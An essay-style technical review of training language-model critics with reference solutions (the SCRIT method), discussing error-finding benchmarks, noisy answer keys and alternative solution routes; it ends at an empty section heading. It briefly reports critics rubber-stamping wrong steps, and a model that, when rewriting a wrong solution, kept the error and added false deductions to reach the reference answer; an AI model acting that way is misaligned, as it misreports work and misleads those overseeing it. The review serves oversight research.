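# Training a critic from reference solutions: contrastive self-critique of step-by-step reasoning

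## What a critic does and why it is shown a correct solution

Large language models solve math and science problems by writing out their reasoning step by step before giving an answer. A critic is a language model that reads a problem and one of these solutions, then writes whether the solution is correct and, if not, where it first goes wrong. The critic can be the same model that wrote the solution or a different one. (In reinforcement learning, "critic" also means a value function, which outputs a numerical estimate of future reward.) Interest in critics comes mostly from the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems on work that is slow or difficult for people to check themselves.

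One way to train a critic is to show a model a correct solution while it writes critiques, then train it to produce the same critiques without that solution.

### The task and its parts

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems and had experts mark the first wrong step in each, if there was one. One of the problems asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution, by a small model, first uses the fact that the cosine repeats every 360°, then correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its third step claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two have opposite signs. The fourth step applies a valid rule to this wrong result and arrives at cos 28°. A good critic accepts the first two steps, marks the third as wrong, and works from there to the correct answer, 152.

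The fourth step shows why the critic's task is to find only the earliest error. The step's algebra is valid but its premise is wrong, so two careful readers could disagree about whether it is an error.

SCRIT (Self-evolving CRITic) is the most fully developed method for training a critic by showing it a correct solution. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply it to mathematical and scientific reasoning. They define a critique as a tuple, c = (e, l, t), where e is a list of comments, one for each step. The conclusion l = (y, j) contains the verdict y, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and the number j of the first step with an error, or −1 if there is none. The correction t is a repaired sequence of steps with its own final answer. For the cosine problem, a good critique has y = 0, j = 3 (counting from one)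 and a correction that ends in 152. The solution under review is the student solution, where the "student" is whichever model wrote it. The term comes from the first version of the paper, *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic* (2025).

A critic is asked to correct a solution as well as find its faults because it can easily reach the right verdict without good reasoning. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people grade critiques from an existing benchmark, and 26% of all the critiques had the right verdict but were of low quality. They therefore judged a critique by the correction it leads to.

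The first of the two usual measures, critique-correction accuracy, is the share of cases in which the correction at the end of a critique reaches the right answer. As RealCritic itself acknowledges, a model can ignore the student solution, solve the problem afresh and score just as well. The second measure, error-identification F1, measures how well the critic locates errors. Let a be the share of wrong solutions in which the critic identifies the first error step, and b the share of right solutions in which it finds no error. Then F1 = 2ab/(a + b), the harmonic mean of the two. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a critic gains little by objecting to everything or to nothing.

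### Why checking the final answer is not enough

When a problem has a known answer, a program can compare it with the last line of a solution with almost no computation. A critic adds the location of the error, since a wrong answer shows only that there is one somewhere. An answer check also passes every solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The ProcessBench annotators found wrong steps in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The share was higher on harder sets, at 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from twelve open models released in 2024 or earlier, so the figures describe an older generation of models.

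*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with much stronger models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a genuine error. Most of the errors were harmless. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were slips that the model repaired before its conclusion, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that left the requested answer unchanged. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of them was for a question about whether the resonance frequency of a muted violin goes up or down. The frequency does fall, but the model answered "down" because the amplitude falls.

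The argument from frequency is therefore weaker now, at least for frontier models on questions of this sort. The sample is small, and the lead author had to settle where the error was in 16 of the 24 cases, so the 16% is weak evidence either way. The problem looks more systematic in smaller models. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the right answers that a 4-billion-parameter model reached by flawed reasoning into six types. "Miracle Steps" are places where the model completes a crucial step, or reaches the answer, through a passage that human annotators could not connect to what came before.

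### Rubber-stamping

The obvious way to get critiques is to use a direct critic, a model that is given the problem and the student solution and asked for a critique. Tang and colleagues report that their direct critic often approved wrong steps without really checking them, which they call rubber-stamping. A rubber-stamped critique reads well enough, but it calls the reasoning in each step sound and concludes that the answer is correct.

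In one experiment, Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to look for errors without access to the answer. Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same series and of the same size as the model that SCRIT trains, objected to 34% of the flawed solutions and 26% of the sound ones, so its objections had very little to do with the errors. Fable 5 did far better, objecting to 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the opposite problem from Qwen, objecting to 97% of the flawed solutions and 92% of the sound ones. The average of its success rates on flawed and sound solutions is a little over one half, about the same as flipping a coin, but their harmonic mean, F1, is about 0.14, which makes F1 the better summary of such a critic. These results show that only some models rubber-stamp solutions, and that making a model more suspicious to correct this can leave it equally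 useless.

This probably happens partly because a reader who can't solve a problem has little to compare the steps with. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) tested this on olympiad problems that models had already got wrong. Each test paired a correct solution with a model's incorrect one, chosen because it contained an obvious fallacy, and the models had to say which was correct. Only DeepSeek and o3-mini beat random guessing, by 7% and 2%. The models date from early 2025 and the problems are about as hard as school mathematics gets, but the models only had to choose between two solutions, one of them obviously wrong.

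The link between solving and judging also appears across models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Among the 21 with post-training, those that solved more problems also tended to judge solutions more accurately. However, the better a model was at solving, the more often it approved incorrect solutions that it or a model from its own family had written. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem is likely to miss the same mistake on review.

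Some evidence points the other way. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), which concerns whether statements follow from clinical texts, models often judged solutions with more than 70% accuracy on tasks where they solved fewer than half. The results ranged from 98–100% on causal attribution to 20–60% on what the study calls compositional grounding. The models only had to judge each solution as a whole, accepting reasoning that led to a right label and rejecting reasoning that led to a wrong one. I would not expect the advantage to carry over fully to a task that also requires naming the faulty step and repairing it.

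### Earlier sources of critiques

If models write poor critiques unaided, they need better ones to train on, and researchers first got these from people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, paid labellers to point out flaws in summaries and fine-tuned language models to imitate them. People who had the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The researchers also compared models' ability to tell that an answer was flawed with their ability to say what the flaw was. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques.

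Written critiques are expensive and difficult to grade. A rater may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint about a program is valid, and may not notice what the critique has missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) addressed this by having contractors insert the errors. A contractor edited model-written code to add a subtle bug, described the bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least one time in three. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to optimise the critic, CriticGPT. Raters who had a description of the known bug agreed with each other more than raters who had none. This is an early case of using a reference to judge critiques, though the reference was a description of the error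 and not a correct solution.

A stronger model can replace the contractors. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to criticise solutions step by step and rewrite them from the first error onwards. They kept a critique of a wrong-answer solution if the rewrite reached the known answer, and a critique of a right-answer solution if it found no fault. Then they fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the critiques they kept. Training also raised the model's accuracy at solving problems without any critique, from 50.4% to 57.6% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, which is more evidence that critiquing and solving are connected. However, the filter discards every critique that objects to a solution with a right answer, and the ProcessBench annotations show that many such objections would be justified on difficult problems.

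Tang and colleagues raise three complaints against all of these sources. The supervisor's ability limits the quality of the critiques; the critiques cost money, whether they come from contractors or a commercial model; and the strongest models have no stronger model to learn from. The third complaint is harder to answer than the first, which is a little overstated. Critic-CoT notes that its teacher gets several attempts at each critique and that only the successful ones are kept, so the student learns from the teacher's best work and could in principle overtake it.

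### Showing the reference, then hiding it

ProcessBench reports the same difficulty with human annotators. They had doctoral-level training in mathematics and only had to find errors, not solve the problems. Yet they hesitated when they were unsure how a problem should be solved, which reduced both their speed and the quality of their labels. The organisers then gave them reference solutions and firmly instructed them to keep checking the student's steps one by one.

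SCRIT shows a model a reference solution before the model criticises a student's solution. A reference solution is a full worked solution that the designers take to be correct, whereas an answer key gives only the final answer. To write the training data, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct receives the problem, the student solution and a reference solution, and works through the reference before it criticises the student solution. In this role it is called a contrastive critic because it contrasts two solutions; no contrastive loss function is involved. During training, the model receives only the problem p and the student solution s, and learns to reproduce the critique f(p, s | s_ref), which consists of the comments, conclusion and correction it wrote earlier with the reference s_ref in view. The finished critic is also used without a reference. SCRIT therefore uses privileged information, which is available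 in training but not in use, and self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce without extra context what it had output with that context.

The method needs reference solutions but no human-written or teacher-written critiques, so Tang and colleagues' description of it as improvement without external supervision needs qualifying, as they partly do themselves. They expect a reference to help because, they argue, different valid solutions to a problem share the same underlying concepts and key strategies. That seems right for most school mathematics, but less clearly so when a student takes an unusual route, since a reference that uses geometry may be little help in judging whether an algebraic argument holds.

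Whether the critic can later work without a reference solution depends on what it wrote when it had one. In the cosine problem, a reference solution would reduce 208° to 152°, and the mismatch with the student's 28° would draw attention to the third step. If the critic then writes that cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, it gives a reason that anyone can check from the problem and the student solution alone, and a model can reasonably learn to find such reasons itself. If it writes only that the third step is wrong because the result should have been 152°, it is judging the step by whether it agrees with the reference (reference matching), and a critic trained on such critiques does not learn anything about cosines.

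## Choosing the problems, the reference solutions and the pairs

Mistakes in the problems, the student solutions or the reference solutions can end up in the critiques. For SCRIT, Tang and colleagues took problems from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems ranging from elementary exercises to competition questions. NuminaMath includes solutions, but some may be wrong, so the team computed new answer keys and had other models write the solutions.

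### Making the answer keys

Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model, solved the problems using code. A reward model then scored the quality of each solution. When the score was above 1.0, the team used the solution's final answer as the reference answer. This left 452,000 problems, a little over half of the collection.

On five benchmarks with known answers, this procedure was right about 75% of the time. People checked the answer keys for 100 random NuminaMath problems and found about 85% correct. A majority vote among NuminaMath's own solutions and those of two models was less accurate.

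A sample of 100 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 85 of the 100 keys were right, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy would run from about 77% to 91% (by Wilson's method), so between about 42,000 and 105,000 of the 452,000 keys would be wrong. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points either way would take a sample of about 1,200 problems.

Some problems have no correct answer because the question contradicts itself or leaves out something the solver needs. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,147 questions for testing whether models notice this. It includes 300 contradictory questions and 115 incomplete ones, but these counts reflect how the researchers built the benchmark, so they are weak evidence of how common such questions are in NuminaMath.

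### Collecting solutions and pairing them

Seven models each wrote one solution per problem. They ranged from maths models with 1.5 billion parameters to large general models such as Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-V2-Chat. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which SCRIT also trains as a critic, then sorted the solutions into right and wrong by their final answers.

Tang and colleagues kept a problem only if it had at least one right and one wrong solution, so that every wrong solution had a possible reference. This also removed problems that all seven models solved or that none did. They then took at most 50,000 right and 50,000 wrong solutions from each model, which left 665,000 problem-solution pairs, half right and half wrong. The cap probably explains most of this balance, since the total is close to the 700,000 that seven models would supply at their limits.

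Models often write unrealistic solutions when asked directly for wrong ones, although this would be a simpler way to get them. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) had models write reasoning that led to a given wrong answer. In one case the model correctly derived 18, then changed the calculation for no reason to get 36. A critic trained on such solutions would learn to spot an arbitrary change near the end, but most real mistakes don't look like that.

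SCRIT pairs each student solution with a reference in two ways. In a correct-incorrect pair, the student solution has a wrong answer and the reference is a random solution with the correct answer. From these pairs, the model learns to find and fix errors. In a correct-correct pair, both solutions have the correct answer, and the reference is chosen at random from the problem's other correct solutions. Tang and colleagues write the critique of a correct solution s⁺ to a problem p as f(p, s⁺ | s_ref), where s_ref is the reference.

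Without correct-correct pairs, the model would only see solutions with errors and would probably learn to object to everything. It can also learn from these pairs that a different route is not an error. In the cosine problem, a student might subtract 720° from 568° to get −152°, then use the fact that an angle and its negative have the same cosine. A reference that goes through 208° contains neither step, so the critic has to check both itself. But a randomly chosen reference may follow almost the same route as the student, in which case the model learns little about alternative methods from the pair.

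Apart from sorting mistakes, the final answers always agree in a correct-correct pair and always disagree in a correct-incorrect pair. If the data contains only these two pairings, a critic can reach the expected verdict just by comparing final answers. To prevent this, the data would also need student solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and are labeled as faulty. Sorting by final answer puts those solutions among the correct ones.

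### What wrong keys do to the data

Suppose that 15% of the keys are wrong, so that 150 of every 1,000 problems have a wrong key. The seven models write 1,050 solutions to these 150 problems. Suppose also that, on each problem, two models give the same wrong answer as the key, three give the true answer and two give some other wrong answer. The sorting step then has these effects:

| Solutions to the 150 problems | Number | Label | Reference |
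|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as the key | 300 | right (mistaken) | wrong |
| True answer | 450 | wrong (mistaken) | wrong |
| Another wrong answer | 300 | wrong | wrong |

A critic that treated its references as correct would approve 300 wrong solutions and report nonexistent errors in 450 correct ones. Even the 300 solutions labeled correctly would get critiques based on a wrong reference.

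The requirement for at least one right and one wrong solution removes some of the problems with wrong keys. If no model repeats the key's mistake, the problem has no "right" solution and drops out. But the requirement also removes problems with good keys, so the error rate could rise or fall. If it removes 40% of the 850 problems with good keys and half of the 150 with wrong keys, about 13% of the remaining keys are wrong. If it removes none of the problems with wrong keys, about 23% are wrong.

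It matters most how often the seven models make the same mistakes as the model that produced the keys. Shared mistakes are likely, because that model and three of the seven are Qwen maths models. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give some idea of how easily a model repeats its own mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding it when its answer matched the key, where the keys were wrong answers the same model had produced earlier. It received 149% more reward on average than it did with correct keys.

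An answer key can also be right but incomplete. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of a set of answers earlier researchers had labelled incorrect were either correct or too doubtful to keep. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and sometimes the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. SCRIT has a language model compare the answers, which should help with differences in form but not with valid answers missing from the key.

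*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a similar pattern in factual question answering. Of 624 answers judged against references, 5 were wrongly accepted and 66 wrongly rejected, mostly because the references were incomplete. In SCRIT, matching the reference answer is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because perhaps 15% of the reference answers are wrong.

The best evidence on how much wrong answer keys harm training comes from models that solve problems, not critics. Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. Five algorithms meant to make training more stable or robust did not recover the loss when half the keys were wrong. A 15% error rate might therefore do only modest harm to a solver, but a critic is affected differently. Instead of producing a misleading reward, a wrong reference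 can lead the critic to write a detailed, false explanation, which the model then learns to imitate. SCRIT's later filtering step catches some of these explanations.

### Whether models follow a wrong reference

A wrong reference does less damage if the critic notices that it is wrong. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested this on 1,151 school and university physics questions. Five models marked the same answers with no reference, with the official solution and with a deliberately false solution containing errors such as a reversed sign or an answer ten times too large.

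The average of the five models' marks differed from the human marks by 12.7% of the available marks without a reference, 8.3% with the official solution and 31.6% with a false solution. In many of the worst cases, the models gave almost no marks to a right answer because it disagreed with the false solution. The prompt included instructions to mark strictly against the supplied solution, so the experiment partly measures how closely the models follow instructions. But it also included instructions to give credit for other methods that were clearly correct.

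*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found the opposite behaviour in factual question answering. When the researchers replaced the reference answer with a wrong name, the judges often ignored it and relied on what they already knew. The difference probably comes from how easily a model can find the answer without the reference, since it may remember a fact but has to work out the answer to a physics problem. If so, critics will be most likely to follow a wrong reference on hard problems, where they most need a correct one.

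*Do Before You Judge* (2025) fits this explanation. Judges answered a question themselves and then used their answer as the reference. They became better at recognising wrong answers when their own answer was right, but judged less accurately when it was wrong.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Even a perfect answer key would not guarantee a good reference solution, because solutions that reach the right answer on harder problems often contain wrong steps, as the ProcessBench annotations show.

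*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* gives an example of a solution that would make a particularly bad reference. A model sets up the wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes x = 73, which is correct. A critic using this solution as its reference might mark a student's correct equation as wrong. In another example, a model analyses a game incorrectly but still gets the right number of winning positions, because its false rule happens to give the same count in the given range.

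Better answer keys cannot catch these references, so their steps need checking. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) prompts a language model to find the earliest flaw in a solution, even when the final answer is right, and to count guesses and skipped steps as flaws. SCRIT could run a similar check on its references before writing any critiques, but the checker would need some of the ability that SCRIT is meant to teach.

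### Which problems and solutions help most

Tang and colleagues tested several choices by training critics on 10,000 examples and changing one feature of the data at a time. They measured a problem's difficulty by counting how many different answers the seven models gave to it.

| Training data | Critique-correction accuracy (%) | Error-identification F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.0 | 37.8 |
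| Standard mix, half right and half wrong | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| 75% right solutions | 55.1 | 38.1 |
| 75% wrong solutions | 56.6 | 41.0 |
| Problems with most different answers first | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Problems with fewest different answers first | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| Only GSM8K and MATH problems | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Student solutions from one model (seven tests) | 55.9–56.5 | 39.2–40.9 |

The differences are small and have no error bars. The last row gives a rough idea of which ones are large enough to take seriously, because F1 varied by 1.7 points across its seven tests even though changing the model that wrote the student solutions seems to matter little.

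By that standard, too many right solutions seem to hurt. With 75% right solutions, F1 is only 0.3 points above the original model's. Tang and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions force the model to look for errors instead of confirming good steps. But 75% wrong solutions worked about as well as an even split, so there is little reason to make more than half of the solutions wrong.

Difficulty had the largest effect on F1, with a gap of 4.2 points between the easiest and the hardest problems. The authors suggest the gap arises because easier problems have clearer concepts and strategies. The answer keys and reference solutions for easier problems may also be correct more often. The experiment can't tell these two explanations apart, and a team that wanted to train on hard problems would need to know which is correct.

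Limiting the problems to GSM8K and MATH, instead of using all nine sources, lowered both measures by 1.4 points, which is modest evidence in favour of variety. The tests of individual models varied only which model wrote the student solutions, so they don't show whether the source of the references matters.

### Human-written, model-written and multiple references

People can write references too, and competition problems often come with official solutions. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) gave six models such solutions to use when grading 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. The references reduced each model's average error. The error fell from 1.68 points to 1.33 for o3, but only from 2.84 to 2.74 for DeepSeek-R1.

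A marking scheme that a model derived from the reference helped every grader more than the reference did. With the scheme alone, o3's error was 1.07. The comparison somewhat favours the scheme, because the human experts had used it to set the correct grades. Even so, it suggests that a list of the important steps may be more useful than a whole solution.

Human-written references are not always reliable. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which people translated questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Model-written solutions are cheaper, and SCRIT often has several for each problem, but related models may make the same mistakes. A builder could reduce this risk by taking the key and the reference from unrelated models.

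Having several references also helps because one solution shows only one way to be right. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), models checking summaries of articles scored 0.769 (where 0.5 is chance) when they saw the article, but only 0.552 when they saw one good summary instead, because they objected to correct sentences. On a different task, where a correct answer repeats the reference, the score with the reference alone was 0.919. A mathematical solution resembles both tasks, since its final answer is usually fixed but its steps can vary.

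The simplest remedy is to tell the critic that other methods are acceptable. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) tells its judge to allow alternative methods and valid shortcuts, but to reject an invalid derivation even if its conclusion matches. *QEDBENCH* (2026) similarly told its human graders to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it differed from the reference.

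Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, instead looked for a reference that resembled the student's approach. They collected many solutions to each olympiad problem from an online forum, had a model group them by similarity, and used the group closest to the student's solution. On 90 problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad, this reduced the average grading error from 1.76 to 1.58 points out of 7. On a second set of olympiad solutions, the error fell only from 2.32 to 2.27. Mahdavi and colleagues compared a matched reference with none, so the gain may come from having any reference at all. SCRIT could easily test whether the match matters wherever a problem has several right solutions, by choosing the closest one instead of a random one. A close match would make the student's error easier to locate but give the critic less practice in accepting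 unfamiliar methods.

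## Writing a critique with the reference in view

SCRIT's contrastive critic writes each critique in four stages. As an example, the problem might be to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The reference solution adds the 33 multiples of 3 and the 20 multiples of 5, then subtracts the 6 multiples of 15, which were counted twice, to get 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

Solution A forgets the overlap:

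1. There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100.
2. There are 20 multiples of 5 up to 100.
3. So 33 + 20 = 53 integers are divisible by 3 or 5.

Solution B reaches the right answer by another route:

1. Divisibility by 3 or 5 follows a pattern that repeats every 15 integers.
2. Each block of 15 contains 7 integers divisible by 3 or 5.
3. Six blocks reach 90 and contain 42 of them.
4. There are 5 more from 91 to 100.
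5. The total is 42 + 5 = 47.

### The four stages

The model first writes a reference analysis, r, from the problem and the reference solution. The analysis lists the key concepts, critical steps and likely pitfalls. Here the concept is counting two overlapping groups, the critical steps are the three counts and the subtraction, and the main pitfall is counting the multiples of 15 twice.

Next, the model uses this analysis to check the student's steps in order. If a step is wrong, the model names the type of error, suggests a fix and stops. It should accept the first two steps of solution A, since 100 ÷ 3 rounds down to 33 and 100 ÷ 5 is 20. It should reject step 3 because the sum includes 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 twice. The model can find this double counting without the reference, but it would need the reference to know that the total should be 47.

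The model then outputs its conclusion, l = (y, j). For solution A this is (0, 3), which means the solution is wrong and the first error is in step 3.

In the last stage, the model corrects the solution. It keeps the student's approach up to the error, as in Critic-CoT by Zheng and colleagues, and finishes correctly from there. For solution A, it keeps the two counts, subtracts 6 and reaches 47. This tests the critique better than copying the reference would, because a model could copy the reference and reach 47 without finding the error in the student's method.

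In the first version of their paper, Tang and colleagues define each stage by the material it draws on:

| Stage | Draws on | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reference analysis | Problem, reference solution | Analysis r |
| Step-by-step critique | Problem, the student's current step, r | Comments e |
| Conclusion | Problem, student solution, e | Verdict and error step l |
| Correction | Problem, student solution, e | Corrected solution t |

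By this definition, the reference affects the verdict only through the comments on the steps. In practice, it probably also affects the verdict directly, because the contrastive critic seems to work from a single prompt and so still has the reference solution and its final answer when it writes the verdict. Tang and colleagues found some critiques that approved every intermediate step and then rejected the final answer, as one would expect if the critic detected that the answer differed from the reference but didn't find the mistake that caused it.

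Yeadon and colleagues restrict the critic more firmly in one of their prompts. The critic judges one step at a time without seeing the later steps or a reference answer, so it can't work backwards from a suspicious ending.

Because the critic stops at the first error, it may miss a later correction. Suppose solution A had a fourth step: "I have counted the multiples of 15 twice, so the answer is 53 − 6 = 47." A critic that stopped at step 3 would call the whole solution wrong.

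*InT* and *ExComm* both explicitly account for errors that are later corrected. *InT* (2026) looks for the first "critical error", defined as one that disrupts the current line of reasoning and is not corrected later. *ExComm* (2026), which concerns AI agents that use tools, has its critic record both the step where an error appears and the step where the agent corrects it. Distinguishing corrected from uncorrected errors matters for models that write down a mistake and then fix it, as some did when Yeadon and colleagues gave them physics questions.

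In *InT*, the model can also rewrite a step before the error so that the student avoids it, or a step after the error so that the student notices it and recovers. For solution A, the second kind of rewrite would look much like the imaginary fourth step.

### Judging a different route

Solution B is a harder test of the critic because almost nothing in it appears in the reference. A good critique might read:

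> Step 1 is correct. Since 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5, adding 15 to a number does not change whether 3 or 5 divides it. Step 2 is correct. The integers in the first block are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15. Step 3 is correct, since 6 × 15 = 90 and 6 × 7 = 42. Step 4 is correct. The remaining integers are 93, 95, 96, 99 and 100. Step 5 is correct. The solution has no errors.

A bad critique might read:

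> Step 1 does not help to solve the problem. Step 2 is wrong. The student should count the multiples of 3 and 5 separately and then subtract the multiples of 15. There is no count of 7 in a correct solution. The first error is in step 2.

The good critique never mentions the reference, and anyone with the problem and solution B could check it. The bad critique treats a difference in method as an error. Training on it would teach the model to object to sound solutions because they differ from a reference it isn't given.

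A critique can also be bad and still reach the right verdict, for example by approving solution B only because it ends in 47. Suppose a student divides 100 by 15, multiplies by 7 to get 46.67, and rounds to 47. The method is wrong even though the answer is right, because for the integers from 1 to 98 it gives 46 instead of 45. A critic that only compares final answers would approve this solution as readily as solution B.

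Designers of proof-grading prompts have tried to prevent the first kind of mistake, where the critic rejects an unfamiliar method. Ma and colleagues tell their grader that the reference is "not necessarily the only valid solution" and use it to show how much a proof must establish. When a proof uses another valid method, the grader matches its steps to equivalent items in the marking scheme. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to prove theorems, uses nearly the same policy and allows deductions only for problems that actually occur in the student's proof.

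This works well for solution B. The reference subtracts 6 so that each multiple of 15 counts once. Solution B lists 15 once in its first block, so it doesn't need the subtraction.

Mahdavi and colleagues add a rule that an alternative step may not contradict key facts in the reference. Solution B passes, because its 7, 42 and 5 count different things from the reference's 33, 20 and 6. The rule would catch a student's claim that there are 34 multiples of 3. But a claim that each block has 6 qualifying integers would not contradict anything stated directly in the reference until the final total. To catch the error before then, the critic would have to list the integers itself.

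### How much valid solutions have in common

The counting problem gives some support to SCRIT's assumption that valid solutions share concepts and strategies. A student using blocks might count 5 multiples of 3 and 3 multiples of 5 in each block, add them to get 8, and finish with 48 + 5 = 53, making the same mistake as in solution A. A warning about double counting, drawn from the reference, would help the critic find the error even though the two routes differ.

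The claim is weaker for some other problems. Suppose the question is how many committees of any size, including zero, can be chosen from ten people. A reference solution might add up the number of committees of each size and use the binomial theorem to get (1 + 1)¹⁰ = 1,024. A student might instead reason that each person is either in or out, which gives ten choices between two options, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a student using the second method adds the ten twos instead of multiplying them, they get 20. An analysis of the binomial theorem would do little to explain that mistake. The critic could tell from the reference that 20 is wrong, but would have to work out why on its own.

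Whether two solutions share a strategy also depends on how broadly one describes strategies. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) treats substitution and elimination as the same method, and its judge starts from the assumption that most solutions might share a high-level strategy. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) counts algebraic manipulation and geometric reasoning as different. Described broadly enough, solution B and its reference both "count every qualifying integer once". That description is useful as a warning but doesn't help anyone check that a block contains 7 qualifying integers.

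*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower definition, under which two correct solutions use different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Two annotators agreed on 80% of 80 pairs, so people can disagree about what counts as the same approach even when they have a definition.

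They then selected 469 problems from MATH that had at least three different approaches, each of which led a small model to the right answer. Across 16 correct solutions per problem, Qwen2.5-3B used an average of 2.3 approaches and Qwen2.5-7B used 2.0, so these models use only some of the approaches that work. After ordinary reinforcement learning, both averages fell to about 1.8.

This suggests that SCRIT's assumption often holds because models tend to solve problems in similar ways, even when other approaches exist. But an average near two is compatible with very different rates of mismatch between the reference and the student's solution. If a problem has two approaches and models use them equally often, a randomly chosen reference will differ from the student's approach half the time. If 90% of solutions use one approach, 16 samples will still contain 1.8 approaches on average, but a random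 reference will differ only 18% of the time. SCRIT also takes its solutions from seven models, which may vary more than repeated attempts by one model.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested more directly how much a reference helps when its steps don't line up with the student's. They asked six models to locate the first error in wrong solutions, using 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 solutions to harder problems from MATH. Each model worked without a reference, with the dataset's reference, and with a version of the reference that the model had first rewritten to follow the student's approach. The table gives the percentage of errors that five of the models located exactly:

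| Model | Grade school: none | Reference | Rewritten | MATH: none | Reference | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

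Choosing a step at random would locate 18.3% of the errors in the grade-school solutions and 9.5% in the harder ones. The reference helped nearly every model, but the best score with it was still only 64.1% on the grade-school solutions and 49.7% on the harder ones. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones would presumably do better.

Rewriting the reference usually helped further. The models already had the right final answer from the original reference, so the extra gain must have come from either the closer match to the student's work or the additional work of writing the correction. The closer match seems to explain at least part of the gain. When Srivatsa and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which errors the critics would locate, the most important feature was how closely the reference matched the student's work up to the error. Whether the critic could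 solve the problem by itself hardly mattered, perhaps because it had a correct solution to consult.

SCRIT finds the error and then corrects the solution, while Srivatsa and colleagues corrected the solution first. A team could add Srivatsa and colleagues' rewriting step to SCRIT, between the reference analysis and the step-by-step critique. It could also match the student's steps to the reference explicitly, as *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) does. *SPARE* also allows a step to match nothing.

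But when Qwen2.5-72B-Math rewrote a student's solution, it often left the first error in place and added false deductions later so that the solution still ended with the reference answer. In the example Srivatsa and colleagues examined, it could solve the same step correctly when working alone. SCRIT's correction stage carries the same risk, since the model has seen the answer it should reach. SCRIT uses the general model of the same size and series, which Srivatsa and colleagues did not test. All their student solutions were wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a reference makes a critic object to sound solutions like solution B.

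Some references help by supplying facts the critic lacks, rather than through shared strategies. *ExComm* gives its critic a reference because the tasks depend on facts that an agent finds on the web, and a critic without those facts tends to misjudge the agent's work. For Solution B, a critic can list the integers from 91 to 100 without seeing the reference. Mathematics is therefore a more suitable subject for a critic that will later work without one.

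### Comparing three ways to write critiques

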